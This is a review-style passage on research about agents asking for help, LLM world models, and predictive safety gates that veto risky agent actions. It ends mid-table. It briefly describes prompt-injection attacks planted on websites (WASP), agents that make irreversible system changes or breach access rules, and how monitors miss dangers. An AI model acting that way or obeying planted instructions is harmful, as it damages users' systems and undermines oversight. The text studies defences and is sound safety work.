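Robot training still usually requires an operator to watch the robot, decide when to step in, and correct it. In *UniIntervene++* (2026), a second learning agent decides when to step in and makes the corrections, and a person can take over as a last resort.

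### Asking for help

A person would have much less to do if the agent could tell when it needed help. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) lets the agent hand any decision to an advisor, who acts in its place while the agent observes. The advisor can be mediocre as long as it never enters a trap and, in every state, has more than some small probability ε of choosing the best long-term action.

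This is enough to solve the two-door problem, which no agent could solve alone. Suppose the agent faces the doors every morning until someone goes through the right-hand one, and ε is 10%. Each time, the advisor has more than a 10% chance of going through that door if the better room is behind it, and no chance if the pit is. The agent can therefore delegate every morning. Either the advisor eventually leads it to the better room or keeps turning left. After 44 left turns in a row, the agent can be confident that the pit is on the right, because the chance of seeing so many if the better room were there is below 1%.

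Kosoy's agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about how the environment works and how the advisor behaves. It picks one according to its current beliefs, follows the best policy for that hypothesis for a while, then picks again. Before each action, it checks whether the advisor might take the same action under every hypothesis that remains plausible, and if not, it delegates to the advisor.

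The guarantee depends on the planning horizon, H = 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many steps ahead the agent considers. The agent's average loss relative to the best possible policy is at most proportional to H^(−1/4), and with high probability the number of delegations is at most proportional to H^(1/4). If the horizon becomes 16 times longer, the limit on delegations only doubles and the limit on average loss halves. The agent can also outperform its advisor. However, the guarantee requires that one of the hypotheses is true and that the environment has a finite number of states. Doubling the number of hypotheses also roughly triples both limits.

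### How often an agent has to ask

A real agent rarely sees exactly the same situation twice, so it needs to judge which situations are similar. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. It measures the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe as the product of its chances at each step, so a low average risk isn't enough.

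They first prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks for help on a shrinking share of steps becomes nearly certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small regions, where knowing the safe action in one region doesn't help the agent in the others. If the agent asks too rarely, it has no advice for most regions and has to guess. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the risk accumulates over a long run.

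To avoid this result, they assume that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. They also assume "local generalization", meaning that advice for one situation is nearly as safe in a similar one:

|μ(x, m(x)) − μ(x, m(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖

Here μ(x, a) is the chance of avoiding catastrophe after action a in situation x, m(x) is the mentor's choice in x, and L limits how quickly the advice becomes unreliable with distance. The agent mostly follows its best guess at the mentor's policy. It occasionally asks the mentor at random times to improve that guess, and it also asks whenever the situation is too far from any in which the mentor recommended the action the agent is about to take. The random questions keep mistakes rare, and the questions about unfamiliar situations keep the risk from each mistake small. As the number of steps grows, the agent becomes almost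 as safe as the mentor over the whole run, and the share of steps on which it asks falls towards zero.

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the guarantee to agents that must also earn reward in an environment with traps. It compares the agent with its mentor, not with the best possible policy. Over T steps, the number of requests for help grows at most in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is how many numbers it takes to describe a situation. The table shows what this implies if we ignore the constants in the formula.

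| Numbers describing a situation (n) | Share of steps with a request, over 1 million steps | How many times longer the run must be to halve that share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 |
| 2 | 10% | 64 |
| 5 | 32% | 4,096 |
| 10 | 53% | About 4.2 million |

These are upper limits for the worst case, and an agent in an orderly environment might ask far less. But describing the situation of an agent working on a company's database would probably take more than ten numbers, so the limits give little assurance that it would become independent soon enough to be useful.

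The agent also needs a suitable measure of similarity. Plaut and colleagues give the example of a 3 mm and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray, which normally carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good measure must treat the two spots as very different. With database commands, the dangerous difference can be as small as a wrong address, as in the July incident.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that becomes cautious without measuring distance. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent also considers it possible to receive −L, a large loss. Once it is used to high rewards, it has little to gain and a lot to lose from trying anything new. It hands control to a mentor whenever its expected future reward, averaged over time, falls to −1 or below. If L is 100, a 2% chance of losing 100 at every step from now on is enough to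 make it hand over control.

The expected number of these safety handovers has a fixed limit, however long the agent runs. The agent also lets mentors take over at random times to learn from them, which over T steps takes up a number of steps roughly proportional to T^(2/3). If L is large enough, the agent will never cause an event that a sufficiently short program can recognize unless a mentor has caused it first. But the ideal agent is impossible to compute, and it is as cautious about harmless novelty as about danger, so it may be unable to achieve things that its mentors can't.

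Experiments suggest that agents have trouble recognizing unfamiliar situations. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) tested agents in CoinRun, a video game where the goal is to collect a coin. Asking for help consistently improved performance, but methods that relied on the agent's internal state asked only after the agent had made mistakes. Further tests suggested that this internal state didn't represent the coin, so it couldn't be used to detect changes to the coin. The safety filter that lost track of the block in the maze had a similar problem.

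### When the helper is wrong or absent

All these guarantees depend on how safe the mentor is. If a mentor has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing a catastrophe at each step, an agent that matches it perfectly will probably cause one within 1,000 steps. Plaut and colleagues suggest that if no mentor is almost always safe, it may be better not to use an agent for the task.

Kosoy's agent is especially sensitive to the advisor's mistakes because it assumes that anything the advisor does is safe. If the advisor runs a risky command and, by luck, no harm results, the agent will rule out every hypothesis in which the command could lead to a trap, and may run it again without asking.

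Human mistakes mattered in both experiments with people. Contractors fell off the edge despite instructions to be careful, and mislabelled frames let the Road Runner agent die far more often. Rahtz and colleagues say they didn't try very hard to prevent contractors' mistakes, so better incentives might help. People are also likely to lose concentration when they have to watch for hours.

The helper may also be unavailable. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents a set of tests in which asking for help carries a penalty and the agent has to learn when to ask without meeting the expert during training. Saunders and colleagues point out that in some environments the person doesn't need to be on call, because the software can block an unfamiliar action until someone has time to review it. That would work for most database migrations but not for a car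 in traffic.

If nobody is available, the agent can still decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that chooses between doing nothing and following a standard policy whose results may be extremely bad. The agent tries the policy only in situations similar enough to familiar ones that a mistake can't be catastrophic, and it gradually learns where acting is worthwhile. This works when situations arise independently from the same source and a few numbers can describe them. If every situation is very different from anything familiar, the agent can't start learning safely.

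## Do language-model agents know when to imagine and when to act?

An agent that has nobody to ask can still try to predict what an action will do. A language model can propose actions, predict their results and judge which result looks best, so an agent built on one can look ahead without a separate planner. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Is Your LLM Secretly a World Model of the Internet?*, built an early agent of this kind, called WebDreamer, to carry out tasks on websites. It repeats four steps:

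1. A language model proposes several actions for the current page, such as clicking a link, and drops any that look irrelevant.
2. For each remaining action, a world model writes a short description of what would change on the page.
3. A language model scores each predicted result as 1 (task complete), 0.5 (on track) or 0 (wrong), and the program averages the scores over several simulations.
4. The agent carries out the action with the highest average, looks at the real page and starts again.

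For example, an agent shopping for a disk might compare clicking "Office Products", clicking "Electronics" and typing "Disk" into the search box.

The main alternative at the time was tree search, which actually takes actions and backs up when they don't help. It does this by resetting the website and replaying the earlier clicks. This works in a sandbox, but nobody can reset a live shop after the agent has placed an order. The table shows the percentage of tasks that each agent completed.

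| Agent | VisualWebArena (sandbox) | Online-Mind2Web (live sites) | Mind2Web-Live (live sites) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No look-ahead | 17.6 | 26.0 | 20.2 |
| WebDreamer, GPT-4o as world model | 23.6 | 37.0 | 25.0 |
| WebDreamer, small untrained world model | 17.2 | 31.0 | 19.2 |
| WebDreamer, same small model after training | 21.9 | 35.0 | 24.0 |
| Tree search with real actions | 26.2 | — | — |

Tree search did best in the sandbox, but it took about 13 minutes per shopping task, compared with three for WebDreamer. Most of WebDreamer's improvement disappeared when Gu and colleagues removed the simulation and had the model score the proposed actions directly. The small world model gave a clear benefit on only one of the three benchmarks until they trained it on 3.1 million recorded web interactions.

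WebDreamer worked best when it simulated only one step ahead. In longer simulations, the model simulated clicks on things missing from the predicted page, so every plan began to look promising.

### Better sources for the predictions

*Web Agents with World Models* reports that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet lacked a world model of the web. It gives the example of an agent that repeatedly buys a non-refundable flight ticket. Later systems have relied less on the language model's guesses.

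Cheng, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *WebATLAS*, sent explorer agents through each website before the test to record what every action they tried led to. The main agent looks up these recorded results instead of inventing them. It also discounts a plan's score V by the uncertainty U of each step:

adjusted score = V × (1 − U₁) × (1 − U₂) × …

Uncertainty lowers the score of a plan from 0.9 to about 0.41 if its steps have uncertainties of 0.1 and 0.5. The agent would prefer a plan that starts at 0.6 but has two steps with uncertainties of 0.1, because its score only falls to about 0.49. On WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks, WebATLAS completed 63.0%, compared with 47.9% for the agent it was built on. However, the explorers found out what a button does by pressing it. That was harmless on the benchmark's practice websites, but on a live website the explorers could make the mistakes the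 map is meant to prevent.

*Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica* (Li, Inan and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator that can run read-only queries on the real system before it predicts anything. In the customer migration, the simulator could count the multi-part surnames before predicting the split. It can also run short programs to compute the exact result, which avoids copying errors.

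The simulator chooses each query after seeing the answer to the last one. Suppose it has to follow a chain of D records, each of which points to one of K possible next records. It then needs at most D + 1 reads. A simulator that has to choose all its reads in advance, and may be wrong with a probability of at most δ, needs at least

(1 − δ − 1/β) Kᴰ

where β is the number of bits in the fact at the end of the chain. With three links, ten possibilities at each and an error rate of 10%, that is four reads compared with almost 900 if the fact is long.

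With GPT-5.4 as the simulator and one imagined attempt per task, the method completed 49% of the retail tasks in τ-bench, a benchmark for agents that use tools, compared with 5% for a simulator that worked from a single prompt. With 16 imagined attempts to choose from, the figures were 77% and 11%. The method assumes that the real state stays fixed during the simulation, so an edit by another user could make a prediction wrong before the agent acts on it.

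### Nine agents with a perfect simulator

In WebDreamer and its successors, the designer decides when the agent simulates. Qian and colleagues left that decision to the agent in experiments published in January 2026. They tested nine models on four interactive tasks: crossing a frozen lake without falling in, walking to a target in a simulated home, moving objects with a robot arm, and Sokoban. Each model worked under three conditions: told nothing about the simulator, told that it could use the simulator, and told to simulate before every real action.

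The simulator was an exact copy of the environment, so poor predictions cannot explain the results. In the table, "Used it" is the share of attempts in which the model simulated at least once when it had the choice. The other columns show success rates.

| Model | Used it | Simulator hidden | Optional | Forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 27% | 27% | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% | 30% |
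| GPT-5 mini | 61% | 41% | 43% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% | 38% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 66% | 42% | 38% | 27% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | over 99% | 35% | 27% | 23% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 7% | 20% | 20% | 8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 53% | 40% | 34% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 22% | 37% | 33% | 24% |

Access to perfect predictions made six of the nine models worse. Only GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini improved, by one and two percentage points. These gains are too small to mean much because each model attempted each task only once. Llama 4 Maverick simulated in almost every attempt and lost eight points, the most of any model.

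Simulating an obvious move wastes a turn, so a low rate of use is not necessarily a mistake. But GPT-5 seldom used the simulator even in Sokoban, where a bad push can be irreversible. It solved only 6% of the puzzles without the simulator, and when it had the choice, it simulated in just 14% of them.

Qian and colleagues used GPT-4o to compare matching attempts with and without the simulator and label why the outcome changed. GPT-4o's main label agreed with human judgement in 82% of the 60 cases they checked. Simulation helped mostly by improving plans and the agent's understanding of the current state. When it hurt, the agent often repeated the same actions, kept replanning without making progress, or misread the prediction. Agents also tended to use the simulator to confirm a single guess rather than compare several.

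In another test, the models could use a video generator as a simulator when answering questions about images. GPT-5 never used it, and having the option changed no model's average accuracy by more than about one point.

### Why forced simulation and extra calls look so harmful

Forcing the agents to simulate lowered every model's average success rate, but the test's turn limit may explain part of the drop. Each attempt could last at most 15 turns, and imagined steps count towards that limit in the algorithm that Qian and colleagues published. When forced to simulate, GPT-4o mini made an average of 12.3 simulations in 14.4 turns. That left about two turns for real actions, down from 9.3 when the simulator was hidden. GPT-5 simulated less and still had about seven turns for real actions, close to the 7.7 it used when the simulator was hidden, and its success rate fell by much less.

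Qian and colleagues argue that the number of steps was not a main cause because it did not differ meaningfully between conditions, but in their own averages every model took at least three more turns per attempt when forced to simulate. On the frozen lake, which GPT-5 could cross in a few turns, it succeeded 77% of the time with the simulator hidden, 89% when it was optional and 91% when it was forced. The other models did not benefit, so the turn limit probably isn't the whole explanation. A fairer test would give imagined steps their own limit.

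Attempts with more simulations also succeeded less often. Qian and colleagues interpret repeated simulation as a sign of unresolved confusion, which would make it more a symptom of difficulty than a cause of failure. Suppose an agent solves 90% of easy puzzles and 20% of hard ones without simulating, and simulation raises its success on hard puzzles to 30%. If it simulates only on hard puzzles, it will succeed in 30% of attempts with simulation and 90% of those without. Simulation would look harmful even though it improved the agent's chances on the hard puzzles. Failed attempts also tend to last longer, which gives the agent more turns to simulate.

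Comparing results on the same tasks with and without access to the simulator avoids this problem. Most models do slightly worse with access, but the losses are much smaller than the link between extra calls and failure would suggest.

Qian and colleagues tested nine models from 2024 and 2025, leaving out Claude and Gemini because of the expense. The results are good evidence that the tested models used simulation badly, but they don't show how well the models of late 2026 would do.

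### Training an agent to imagine

*Train an Imaginative Agent* (October 2026), by researchers at the University of California, Berkeley and elsewhere, describes Agima, a method for training a single model that can read and produce both text and images. The model proposes a move, draws the scene it expects to follow, then continues planning from that picture.

The training has two stages. In the first, the model copies worked examples of three kinds of planning. Some follow a single plan from start to finish, some pause to test an alternative move, and others compare two complete plans. The second stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model receives a reward only if its chosen actions complete the task. The reward changes only how the model reasons in text, and the model gets no human labels for when to imagine.

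The researchers tested the model after the first stage in four environments: a maze, Sokoban, Pacman and a task of pushing a T-shaped block into place. They trained it on easier versions and tested it on harder ones. For comparison, they trained the same starting model on the same tasks to choose actions without drawing anything. In the first three columns below, the agent saw the real scene only once every five actions.

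| Task | No imagining | Own imagined pictures | True pictures of its planned moves | Real scene after every action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, four boxes | 2% | 40% | 43% | 47% |
| Pacman | 1% | 37% | 81% | 84% |
| Maze | 23% | 40% | 69% | 62% |
| Pushing a block | 1% | 18% | 47% | 42% |

Imagining helped a lot in all four tasks. When blank pictures replaced the imagined ones, success fell to 8% in the maze and to 1% or less in the other tasks, so the agent was using what the pictures showed. In Sokoban, the agent's imagined pictures were almost as useful as true ones. In Pacman they were much less useful, and seeing the real scene after each action more than doubled the agent's success rate.

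The advantage shrank when the agent had to go longer without seeing the real scene. With no real observations after the start, it solved 19% of the Sokoban puzzles, while the version that did not imagine solved none. But the two did equally badly at pushing the block.

Reinforcement learning on Sokoban puzzles with three boxes taught the agent to be more selective about when to imagine a second plan. Before this stage, the first plan had failed in only 32% of the cases where the agent imagined a second. Afterwards, it imagined a second plan only when it predicted that the first would fail. In puzzles where two plans failed, it sometimes tried a third, although its training examples had never contained more than two.

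The agent also became more likely to test alternatives at points where a wrong move could make the puzzle unsolvable, though it did not draw more pictures overall. The version that did not imagine solved almost none of the harder test puzzles, even after the same reinforcement learning.

The agent always imagined at least one plan, and the researchers decided how often it would see the real scene, so the agent still did not have the full choice between acting and imagining.

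### Training the gate alone

*When and How Much to Imagine* more cleanly isolates the decision of when to imagine. It trains only a small policy model to make that decision and keeps the world model and the model that answers the questions fixed. In an initial test, always imagining helped with only 14% of the questions and was unnecessary for 54%.

The policy model earns 1 for a correct answer, loses 0.1 for each camera movement it imagines, and loses 0.5 if it answers wrongly without imagining any. Without the last penalty, imagining three movements would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a correct answer by more than 30 percentage points. With the penalty, an agent that has a 60% chance of being right needs an improvement of only 10 points. An agent with less than a 40% chance should imagine the three movements even if they don't improve its chance at all, so the reward is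 deliberately designed to favour imagining when the agent is unsure.

With GPT-4o answering the questions, accuracy depended on what controlled the imagining:

| What decides when to imagine | Accuracy | Average calls to the world model |
|---|---|---|
| Never imagine | 60.3% | 0 |
| Always imagine | 69.3% | 12.34 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 69.3% | 0.72 |
| Small model, prompted | 71.3% | 1.81 |
| The same small model, trained | 77.3% | 3.03 |

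The small model imagined too rarely when trained without the penalty for wrong skips, and its accuracy was only 62.7%. The Imagination-based Planner also learned its gate from rewards and penalties, but it started from a network with no general knowledge.

Other methods train related skills. *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) first trains a language model to predict what it will observe after each action. This made the model better at acting, and adding ordinary reinforcement learning gave better results than ordinary reinforcement learning alone. *Imagine-then-Plan* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on imagined rollouts whose length changes with the task and the agent's progress. *Internalizing the Future* (2026) trains a single model to predict, before it acts, the consequences that matter for its plan.

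### Looking when more simulation won't help

Even an agent that simulates well may start from a wrong idea of the present. *Towards a Belief-Based World Model for LLM Agents* (Kumar, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car about to change lanes. If the car can't see its blind spot, it can simulate the manoeuvre many times, find only safe outcomes, and then hit another car that was already there, so it should check the blind spot first.

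Suppose there is a 5% chance that another car is in the lane. Ten simulations that each draw a random possibility would all show a clear lane 60% of the time. The agent would need 59 simulations to have a 95% chance of seeing the car at least once. If the world model output the 5% probability directly, the agent would know at once that it should look.

A belief-based world model therefore keeps a belief, which is a probability for each possible present state given everything the agent has seen and done:

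bₜ = P(sₜ | o₁, …, oₜ, a₁, …, aₜ₋₁)

where o stands for an observation. The agent can ask what the model believes about the present as well as what would happen after an action. If the belief is uncertain about something important, the agent can take a real step to find out. For example, if a mug is equally likely to be in any of five cupboards, each starts at 20%. When the agent opens one and finds no mug, that cupboard drops to zero and the others rise to 25%.

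Kumar and colleagues tested three language models in text-based games about household chores, science experiments and moving around a grid. Access to both beliefs and simulation helped in every case, and generally helped more than access to either alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 could already do most of the chores and experiments, so it gained only a little efficiency there, but it improved substantially in the grid game. A record of what the agent had seen helped less than a full belief, so the benefit did not come from memory alone.

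In one task, Sonnet had to find and heat an egg that the game had placed in a garbage can. With simulation alone, it used up all its actions searching more likely places. When it had the belief model, it got a list of possible locations, ruled out the obvious ones by looking, and then checked the garbage can.

The experiment's main weakness is also visible in that example. The researchers had given the belief model the game's placement rules, which determine where an egg could be, but the simulator could only check whether an action was allowed, not predict its full result. The experiment shows that accurate beliefs are useful, but a company would have to find another way to get accurate beliefs about its own database.

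### Prompting, training or ability?

Better prompts alone seem unlikely to solve the problem. The agents that Qian and colleagues tested already had instructions and demonstrations. Stronger instructions made the agents simulate more often but did not make them use the results better. Even with the stronger instructions, GPT-5 ignored the simulator in about one attempt in ten.

Lack of ability isn't a sufficient explanation either. GPT-4o gained between 5 and 11 percentage points on web tasks when WebDreamer's fixed loop controlled when it simulated and how it compared the results, even though its predictions were imperfect. When it had a perfect simulator but had to manage the process itself, it lost four points. The tasks were different, so the comparison only suggests that GPT-4o was better at using predictions than at deciding when to ask for them. Ability does matter, both for making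 predictions, as WebDreamer's small world model shows, and for deciding when to ask for them. On the spatial questions, when all the models relied on prompting, three of four more capable models were better than the small one at deciding when to ask, with GPT-4o the exception. After training, the small model did better than all four except OpenAI's o1.

The evidence best supports a lack of suitable training as the explanation. Training the small model raised accuracy by six points when GPT-4o answered the spatial questions, but by less than one point when o1 answered them. Agima shows that a reward for success can also teach an agent to compare plans when its first one looks bad. But these experiments used fairly small models on games and image questions. A current frontier model might already do much better than the nine older models if given the same choice.

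Agima learned to look ahead before irreversible moves because a bad push in Sokoban loses the game. On a company's database, an irreversible action can complete the assigned task but damage something else. If an agent earned its reward whenever the new name columns were correct, breaking the old billing program would not reduce that reward, so training would give the agent no reason to check for that damage.

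## Does a predicted outcome make a good veto?

If training gives an agent no reason to look for side effects, a designer can add a permission check that vetoes actions based on their predicted results, as safety filters do for robots.

Most permission checks judge an action by how it looks when the agent proposes it. *SafePred* (Chen, Liao and colleagues, 2026) calls these checks reactive and describes a case where one would probably fail. An agent had to get a project running on a computer with the wrong version of the programming language Python. It could have installed the right version for that project alone, but it tried to change the version used by the whole computer. This looks like a routine upgrade and solves the immediate problem, but it could break the computer's package managers and some critical services, which depend on the old version. Repairing them could mean reinstalling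 the operating system.

Harm can also build up over several harmless-looking steps. *DreamGuard* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that finds an internal file, moves it to a workspace folder and later creates a public link to it. *Outcome-Aware Agents* (Madapathi, 2026) describes a database migration that does what the user asked but also removes a rule linking two tables, which other programs rely on.

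A reactive check could catch any of these only if somebody had thought to write a specific rule for it, while a predictive check might catch them without one. But as *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out, a wrong prediction can also make an unsafe action look acceptable.

### How SafePred works

SafePred checks agents that operate a computer through its screen. Its world model is a language model, which receives six things before each action:

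- a text description of the current screen
- the proposed action
- the task
- a set of written safety policies
- up to seven of the agent's most recent steps
- the agent's current plan

The world model writes a short-term prediction of what will change on the screen and a long-term prediction of how the action will affect the whole task, such as by moving it forward or creating an irreversible obstacle. SafePred doesn't use a rollout for the long-term prediction, because Chen and colleagues consider long simulations unreliable when the screen can change unexpectedly or an attacker can alter it.

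The same model then lists the policies that the predicted results would violate. Most of these policies come from safety documents, but one general policy requires every action to serve the task. A fixed formula turns the list into a risk score, and the action runs only if the score is at or below a preset threshold.

If the score is too high, the world model returns an explanation of the problem and a suggested alternative. The agent revises its plan and proposes another action, up to a maximum number of attempts. In one case, an agent was about to write the placeholder "password" into a command that needed administrator rights. The world model predicted a lasting security risk, because the password could end up in logs or shared code. After this feedback, the agent stopped and waited for a person to enter the password.

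### What SafePred's results show

Chen and colleagues tested SafePred on two benchmarks. In WASP, attackers plant instructions on websites to mislead the agent. OS-Harm includes similar attacks as well as tasks where the agent could cause harm through its own bad decisions. The agent ran on GPT-4o, while SafePred and a reactive check called HarmonyGuard both ran on Qwen3-Max.

| Check | OS-Harm: policies followed | OS-Harm: tasks completed | WASP: policies followed | WASP: tasks completed |
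|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87% | 22% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| General safety instructions | 95% | 16% | 77.4% | 54.8% |
| HarmonyGuard | 93% | 24% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99% | 35% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

SafePred did best on every measure, and its largest gains were on WASP. But Chen and colleagues classify all of WASP's attacks as short-term risks, so those gains are weak evidence of how well SafePred handles delayed harm like the Python upgrade.

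The evidence on delayed harm comes from 44 of the 100 OS-Harm tasks. The agent followed the policies in 41 of them with no check, 41 with HarmonyGuard and all 44 with SafePred. With general safety instructions, it also followed them in all 44 but completed only one task. SafePred without its long-term prediction did no better than no check. This suggests that the prediction helped, but the difference is only three tasks, and a language model judged whether the agent had followed the policies.

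SafePred completed 25% of these 44 tasks. The paper reports 35%, but that is the rate for all 100 OS-Harm tasks. SafePred completed 35 tasks overall, including 24 of the 56 short-term ones, which leaves 11 of the 44. With no check, the agent completed 10 of the 44.

SafePred used 1.9 times as many tokens (the units of text a language model processes) as the unchecked agent and took three times as long. HarmonyGuard took about the same time as SafePred.

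### Other predictive checks

*DreamGuard* describes a much faster check that takes 25 milliseconds per action. A small neural network keeps a compact summary of the agent's run and predicts how the proposed action would change that summary, without writing the prediction out. It then produces one score for immediate harm and another for harm that is building up. A high score for immediate harm blocks the action, and a high combined score puts it on hold.

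Lin and colleagues found that DreamGuard stepped in before the first hazardous action in 96.3% of unsafe long runs. A check that immediately stopped every run would score 100% on that measure, so a live test is more informative. In that test, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9% and a task utility of 90.4%, the best balance of any check they tested. *JANUS* (2026) similarly trains a model to recognize current risks and anticipate later ones, and *SeerGuard* (2026) predicts the result of each action on a phone's screen.

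In *DreamPhase*, Hamidi, Ye and Plataniotis test an agent that imagines several plans and acts on the best one. They report that on a simulated shopping site it took a fifth as many irreversible actions, counted from incident logs, as an agent that searches by trying things for real. But it also made fewer than 10 real calls per task, compared with about 40 for the other agent. An agent that takes a quarter as many real steps will usually take fewer irreversible ones, even if it is no more careful about each step.

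Papernotes' third-party summary of *DreamPhase* gives the averages as 39.8 and 9.3 real calls. At those averages, a fivefold drop in irreversible actions would reduce their share of all real calls by only about 14%. According to the summary, DreamPhase's gate tests how uncertain the agent is about its imagined plan, not whether the plan would cause harm. DreamPhase is therefore better evidence for replacing real trial and error with imagined steps than for vetoing actions with harmful predicted outcomes.

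### Advice and constraint

A prediction can serve as advice, which the agent is free to ignore, or as a constraint, which stops the action from running. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compared both uses with a baseline that had no predictions. In the advice condition, the agent could ask a world model about an action before deciding whether to take it. In the constraint condition, a gate checked actions before they ran and sent rejected ones back to the agent for revision, much as SafePred does. In the main tests, each agent's own language model also served as its world model.

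In the first environment, HarnessAudit, an agent does digital work with limits on which tools and information it may use. The safety score measures how well the agent stays within those limits, and the completion score gives partial credit. Both are out of 100.

| Agent | Safety: no prediction | Safety: advice | Safety: constraint | Completion: no prediction | Completion: advice | Completion: constraint |
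|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 83.6 | 84.4 | 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 88.1 | 88.2 | 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 85.7 | 84.2 | 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 89.8 | 83.3 | 85.2 |

The constraint raised all four agents' safety scores by 3 to 10 points. It barely changed Gemini's completion score but lowered GLM's by more than 8 points. Advice improved safety for two agents and reduced it for the other two.

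The second environment, IS-Bench, simulates household chores with hazards. The table shows the percentage of chores each agent completed and the percentage it completed with every safety check confirmed.

| Agent | Completed safely: no prediction | Completed safely: advice | Completed safely: constraint | Completed: no prediction | Completed: advice | Completed: constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
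| Qwen3.5-27B | 23.0 | 24.2 | 22.4 | 77.6 | 77.6 | 77.6 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 20.4 | 20.0 | 33.0 | 96.2 | 96.8 | 92.6 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 28.3 | 28.9 | 21.2 | 98.7 | 96.6 | 94.2 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 27.5 | 22.0 | 26.0 | 97.5 | 95.0 | 94.0 |

Without predictions, the agents completed most chores but fewer than 30% of them safely, so a good veto could have helped a lot. The constraint clearly helped only Gemini, and it made GLM worse. GPT-5.6-Terra's rate of safe completion fell by 1.5 points across all runs but rose by 2.2 points across the runs where the safety checks gave a clear result.

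Some of these differences may be chance. GPT-5.6-Terra never asked for a prediction during the household chores, yet its rate of safe completion was 5.5 points lower when advice was available. Predictions can't explain that drop, though the extra instructions might. In HarnessAudit, three sets of runs by Qwen without predictions scored 76.8, 77.4 and 78.8 for safety, so a change of one or two points there could be chance.

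The agents seldom asked for advice, doing so in 25% to 47% of HarnessAudit tasks and at most 16% of household chores. Qian and colleagues likewise found that agents seldom used their optional simulator. In HarnessAudit, the agents usually changed their next action after receiving advice, but Zhao and colleagues found that the rate of correction from an unsafe action to a safe one was only 0% to 20%.

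Advice can also give false reassurance. One agent consulted the world model before filing a compliance report because the filing was irreversible. The model predicted zero risk, so the agent filed the report, and the benchmark recorded a violation of an access rule. Zhao and colleagues tested Qwen with three different world models. With each one, advice lowered Qwen's safety score by 3 to 6 points, while the constraint raised it by 3 to 8 points.

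The constraint used many more tokens because every revised action needed a new prediction. Average token use per task rose from about 135,000 to 850,000 in HarnessAudit (6.3 times as many) and from 45,000 to 141,000 in the household chores (3.2 times).

### Accuracy and missed dangers

Zhao and colleagues also tested seven models' predictions on recorded runs, where the predictions could not affect the agent. They found that a model could be fairly accurate overall but miss many dangers. This is possible because most actions are harmless. *SABER* (2025), a study of agents that handle airline and retail requests, found that failures cluster in the small share of steps that change something.

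Suppose an agent proposes 1,000 actions, 20 of which are dangerous:

| Check | Dangerous actions caught | Harmless actions refused | Accuracy | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allows everything | 0 of 20 | 0 of 980 | 98.0% | 100% |
| Lenient | 10 of 20 | 10 of 980 | 98.0% | 50% |
| Strict | 18 of 20 | 49 of 980 | 94.9% | 10% |

The strict check is the least accurate, but it is the only one that catches most of the dangers. Another drawback is that 49 of its 67 refusals are false alarms, which its miss rate doesn't measure.

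Chen and colleagues report that SafePred labelled 90.6% of steps in recorded WASP runs correctly and wrongly flagged 4.5% of the safe ones. They don't report what share of the dangerous steps it missed, but their other figures limit the possible range. GuardAgent, a reactive check in the same test, labelled 78.9% of steps correctly and wrongly flagged 6.2% of the safe ones. Even if it missed every dangerous step, about 16% of the steps would have to be dangerous to produce those figures. If 16% were dangerous, SafePred missed about 35% of them. If half were dangerous, it missed about 14%. SafePred's miss rate was lower than those of the three reactive checks whatever share of the steps was dangerous, but it could still have missed many dangerous steps despite its 90.6% accuracy.

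Zhao and colleagues also asked the models about later actions, up to the sixth in HarnessAudit and the third in the household chores, counting the proposed action as the first. Several models, though not all, caught far fewer dangers beyond the first action, even when their accuracy hardly changed. Qwen-AgentWorld, a model built to simulate agents' environments, declined comparatively little when it judged later risks directly. Qwen3.5-27B judged the sixth action more accurately when it simulated the run step by step than when it judged that action directly, but it caught fewer dangers.

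Predicting the sixth action is difficult partly because the model also has to predict what the agent will do in the meantime. The recorded run is only one possibility, so a sensible warning counts as a false alarm if the agent happened to avoid the danger. A gate meant to prevent delayed harm has the same difficulty, since it has to allow or block an action before the agent chooses its next one.

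### When the prediction is deliberately wrong

Zhao and colleagues corrupted the feedback in five ways to test whether the agents used the content of the predictions. They removed the explanation, damaged its key words, replaced it with irrelevant text, replaced it with filler, or reversed the whole prediction so that dangerous actions appeared safe and safe ones dangerous. In a separate test, they replaced the prediction with the result of running the action in a sandbox. The table shows some of the results for Qwen3.5-27B in HarnessAudit.

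| Feedback | Gate's verdict | Safety | Completion |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No gate | 76.8 | 83.6 |
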